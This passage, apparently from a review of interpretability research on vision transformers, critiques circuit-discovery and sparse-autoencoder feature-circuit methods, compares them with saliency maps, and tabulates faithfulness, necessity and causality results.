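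This large gap contrasts with the near tie between ACDC and EAP-IG on *InterpBench*. Redundancy might explain part of the gap. An edge-by-edge search keeps only one of two duplicates, whereas a method that scores all edges at once may keep both. If so, Vi-CD's circuits are smaller partly because they are less complete. Żukowska and colleagues also suspect redundancy, because circuits for one class from different samples of images had a Jaccard index of only 0.6 to 0.8, which they interpret as several overlapping subgraphs performing the same function. Some of this variation must be sampling noise, since the circuits became steadily more alike as the number of images rose from 8 to 128.

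The accuracy score also misses false positives. A zebra circuit is tested only on zebras, so it could pass even if it classified every horse as a zebra. A better check is to combine the circuits for two classes and test the result on both. Żukowska and colleagues report that such combinations can tell the classes apart without further training.

Inpainting also determines what the circuit can contain. It removes the whole animal, so the circuit may include edges that detect animals in general. Replacing the zebra with a horse would isolate what is specific to zebras. The background is the same in both images, so any edge that carries only background information looks irrelevant. Żukowska and colleagues consider this an advantage because it directs the search towards the object. But if a classifier recognised wolves partly by the snow behind them, the circuit would leave out the edges that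 detect the snow, and measuring its accuracy would not reveal this, because the inpainted image still supplies the snow.

Some visual tasks allow cleaner pairs. For their matched picture and text tasks, Nikankin and colleagues took the replacement activations from a prompt with a different answer. But no single word corresponds to a single patch, so they had to ignore position when comparing how the picture and text circuits process their data. The picture circuits needed 15% of the components and the text circuits 7%, mainly because images take up more positions.

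Researchers also control exactly what changes when they add written words to an image. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, can mistake a photograph for an orange if the word "orange" is written on it. Żukowska and colleagues took 13 words that worked well as attacks, found circuits for them, and weakened the signals that the writing added along the circuits' edges. With large lettering, successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell from 57.0% to 55.8%. They chose the strength of the intervention to reduce attacks by 90%, so the drop in attacks is not informative by itself. The evidence for the circuits is the small loss of accuracy and the much weaker effect of the same treatment on random edges.

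Intervening on random edges helped more in a second experiment, where captions with weapon words misled the model. Intervening on weapon circuits reduced the error rate from 11.7% to about 5%, while using random edges reduced it to about 9%. Roughly 40% of the improvement therefore did not depend on finding the right circuit.

### Circuits of neurons and circuits of features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) builds circuits from sparse autoencoder features, with a separate autoencoder trained on the residual stream at each layer. It links features in neighbouring layers, skipping the attention heads and MLP layers between them, and averages each feature over all the patches. It first selects the last-layer features with the largest estimated effects on the class score. It then works back to the input one layer at a time, selecting the features with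 the largest estimated effects on those already chosen.

The study scores the circuits in three ways. Faithfulness places the circuit's class score on the usual scale from the empty circuit to the full model. The score the study calls completeness actually measures necessity. For causality, which concerns the steps inside the circuit, the study ablates the chosen features in one layer and measures the proportional fall in the activations of the chosen features in later layers. The table gives results for a standard ImageNet transformer, averaged over different circuit sizes and 1,500 images.

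| Circuit | Faithfulness | Necessity | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9% | 81.0% | – |
| Selected neurons | 61.4% | 94.2% | – |
| Random features | 30.2% | 78.1% | 35.6% |
| Selected features | 94.1% | 99.6% | 54.5% |

Features clearly beat neurons on faithfulness, and the difference was larger in CLIP (82.3% against 32.4%). But only a few features are active at once, so a given number of them will tend to capture more of the activation than the same number of neurons. The result therefore does not prove that features are the network's real units. The gradient method also mattered. Before correction for noisy gradients, the best neuron circuits scored 26.3%, hardly better than random ones.

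The necessity scores mean little, because removing random parts already destroys about 80% of the class score. Causality is more informative because it tests the proposed steps rather than the final output. On causality, the selected features beat random ones by about 19 points, a much smaller margin than on faithfulness. The study also caps faithfulness at 100%, so a circuit that scores higher than the full model counts as a perfect match.

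Averaging over patches makes the circuits readable but hides where in the image effects occur. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) faced the same problem in *DifFRACT* when they applied attribution graphs to transformers that generate images. A graph for a single image feature typically had over 10,000 nodes before they merged positions, and they warn that merging can hide effects that cancel. For example, if a feature contributes 2 on the left of an image and −2 on the right, the merged graph shows 0.

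The circuits are nevertheless easy to follow. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, features for green lead to features for round shapes, then round fruit, and finally this variety of apple. Another circuit builds curves out of lines and lines out of colour contrasts. InceptionV1 does the same, which is some evidence for universality across very different designs. One of the circuits contains an error node, so part of its input is unexplained.

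The study also looked for unwanted cues in seven ImageNet classes. The circuit for "freight car", for example, contained a feature for graffiti. For every class, the researchers found the cue by examining one image. Removing the features responsible made the model better at telling real members of a class from images that contained only the cue. The area under the curve, a measure of this ability on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.854 to 0.904, and overall accuracy fell by only 0.1 points. But earlier research had already identified all seven cues, so the researchers knew what to look for. Knowing the cue in advance is the easier of Adebayo and colleagues' two conditions, and saliency maps also did fairly well in it when the cue was visible.

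### Maps and circuits on the same question

None of these studies scores saliency maps and circuits on the same model and question. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* argues that maps show only where a model looks, not what it has learned, but does not measure the difference. Żukowska and colleagues compare Vi-CD only with other circuit methods and random edges.

Researchers could compare the methods directly using Zhou and colleagues' photographs. They could train a vision transformer on watermarked images with random labels, then test whether each method reveals that the network uses the watermark. A map would pass if its scores were concentrated on the watermark, and a circuit would pass if its first edges carried information from those patches. Repeating the test on a second network that ignores the watermarks would measure false alarms. Until someone runs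 such a test, readers cannot rank the two generations of methods from the results below, because each row measures something different.

| Method and study | Claim tested | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, Zhou and colleagues | The map marks the only informative region | Share expected from a random map | Best method gives 69% of attribution to 40% of the image |
| Saliency maps, Adebayo and colleagues | The map reveals a misleading cue | Networks that ignore the cue | Marks visible cues, but also when the network ignores them |
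| Circuit search, *InterpBench* | The search recovers a planted circuit | Known circuits in 86 transformers | ACDC and EAP-IG about equal, ACDC ahead of subnetwork probing |
| Vi-CD, Żukowska and colleagues | The circuit still recognises its class | Random edges, EAP and EAP-IG | About a tenth of the edges that EAP-IG needs |
| Feature circuits, *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | The circuit recovers the class score, and its features affect one another | Random features | Faithfulness 94.1% against 30.2%, causality 54.5% against 35.6% |
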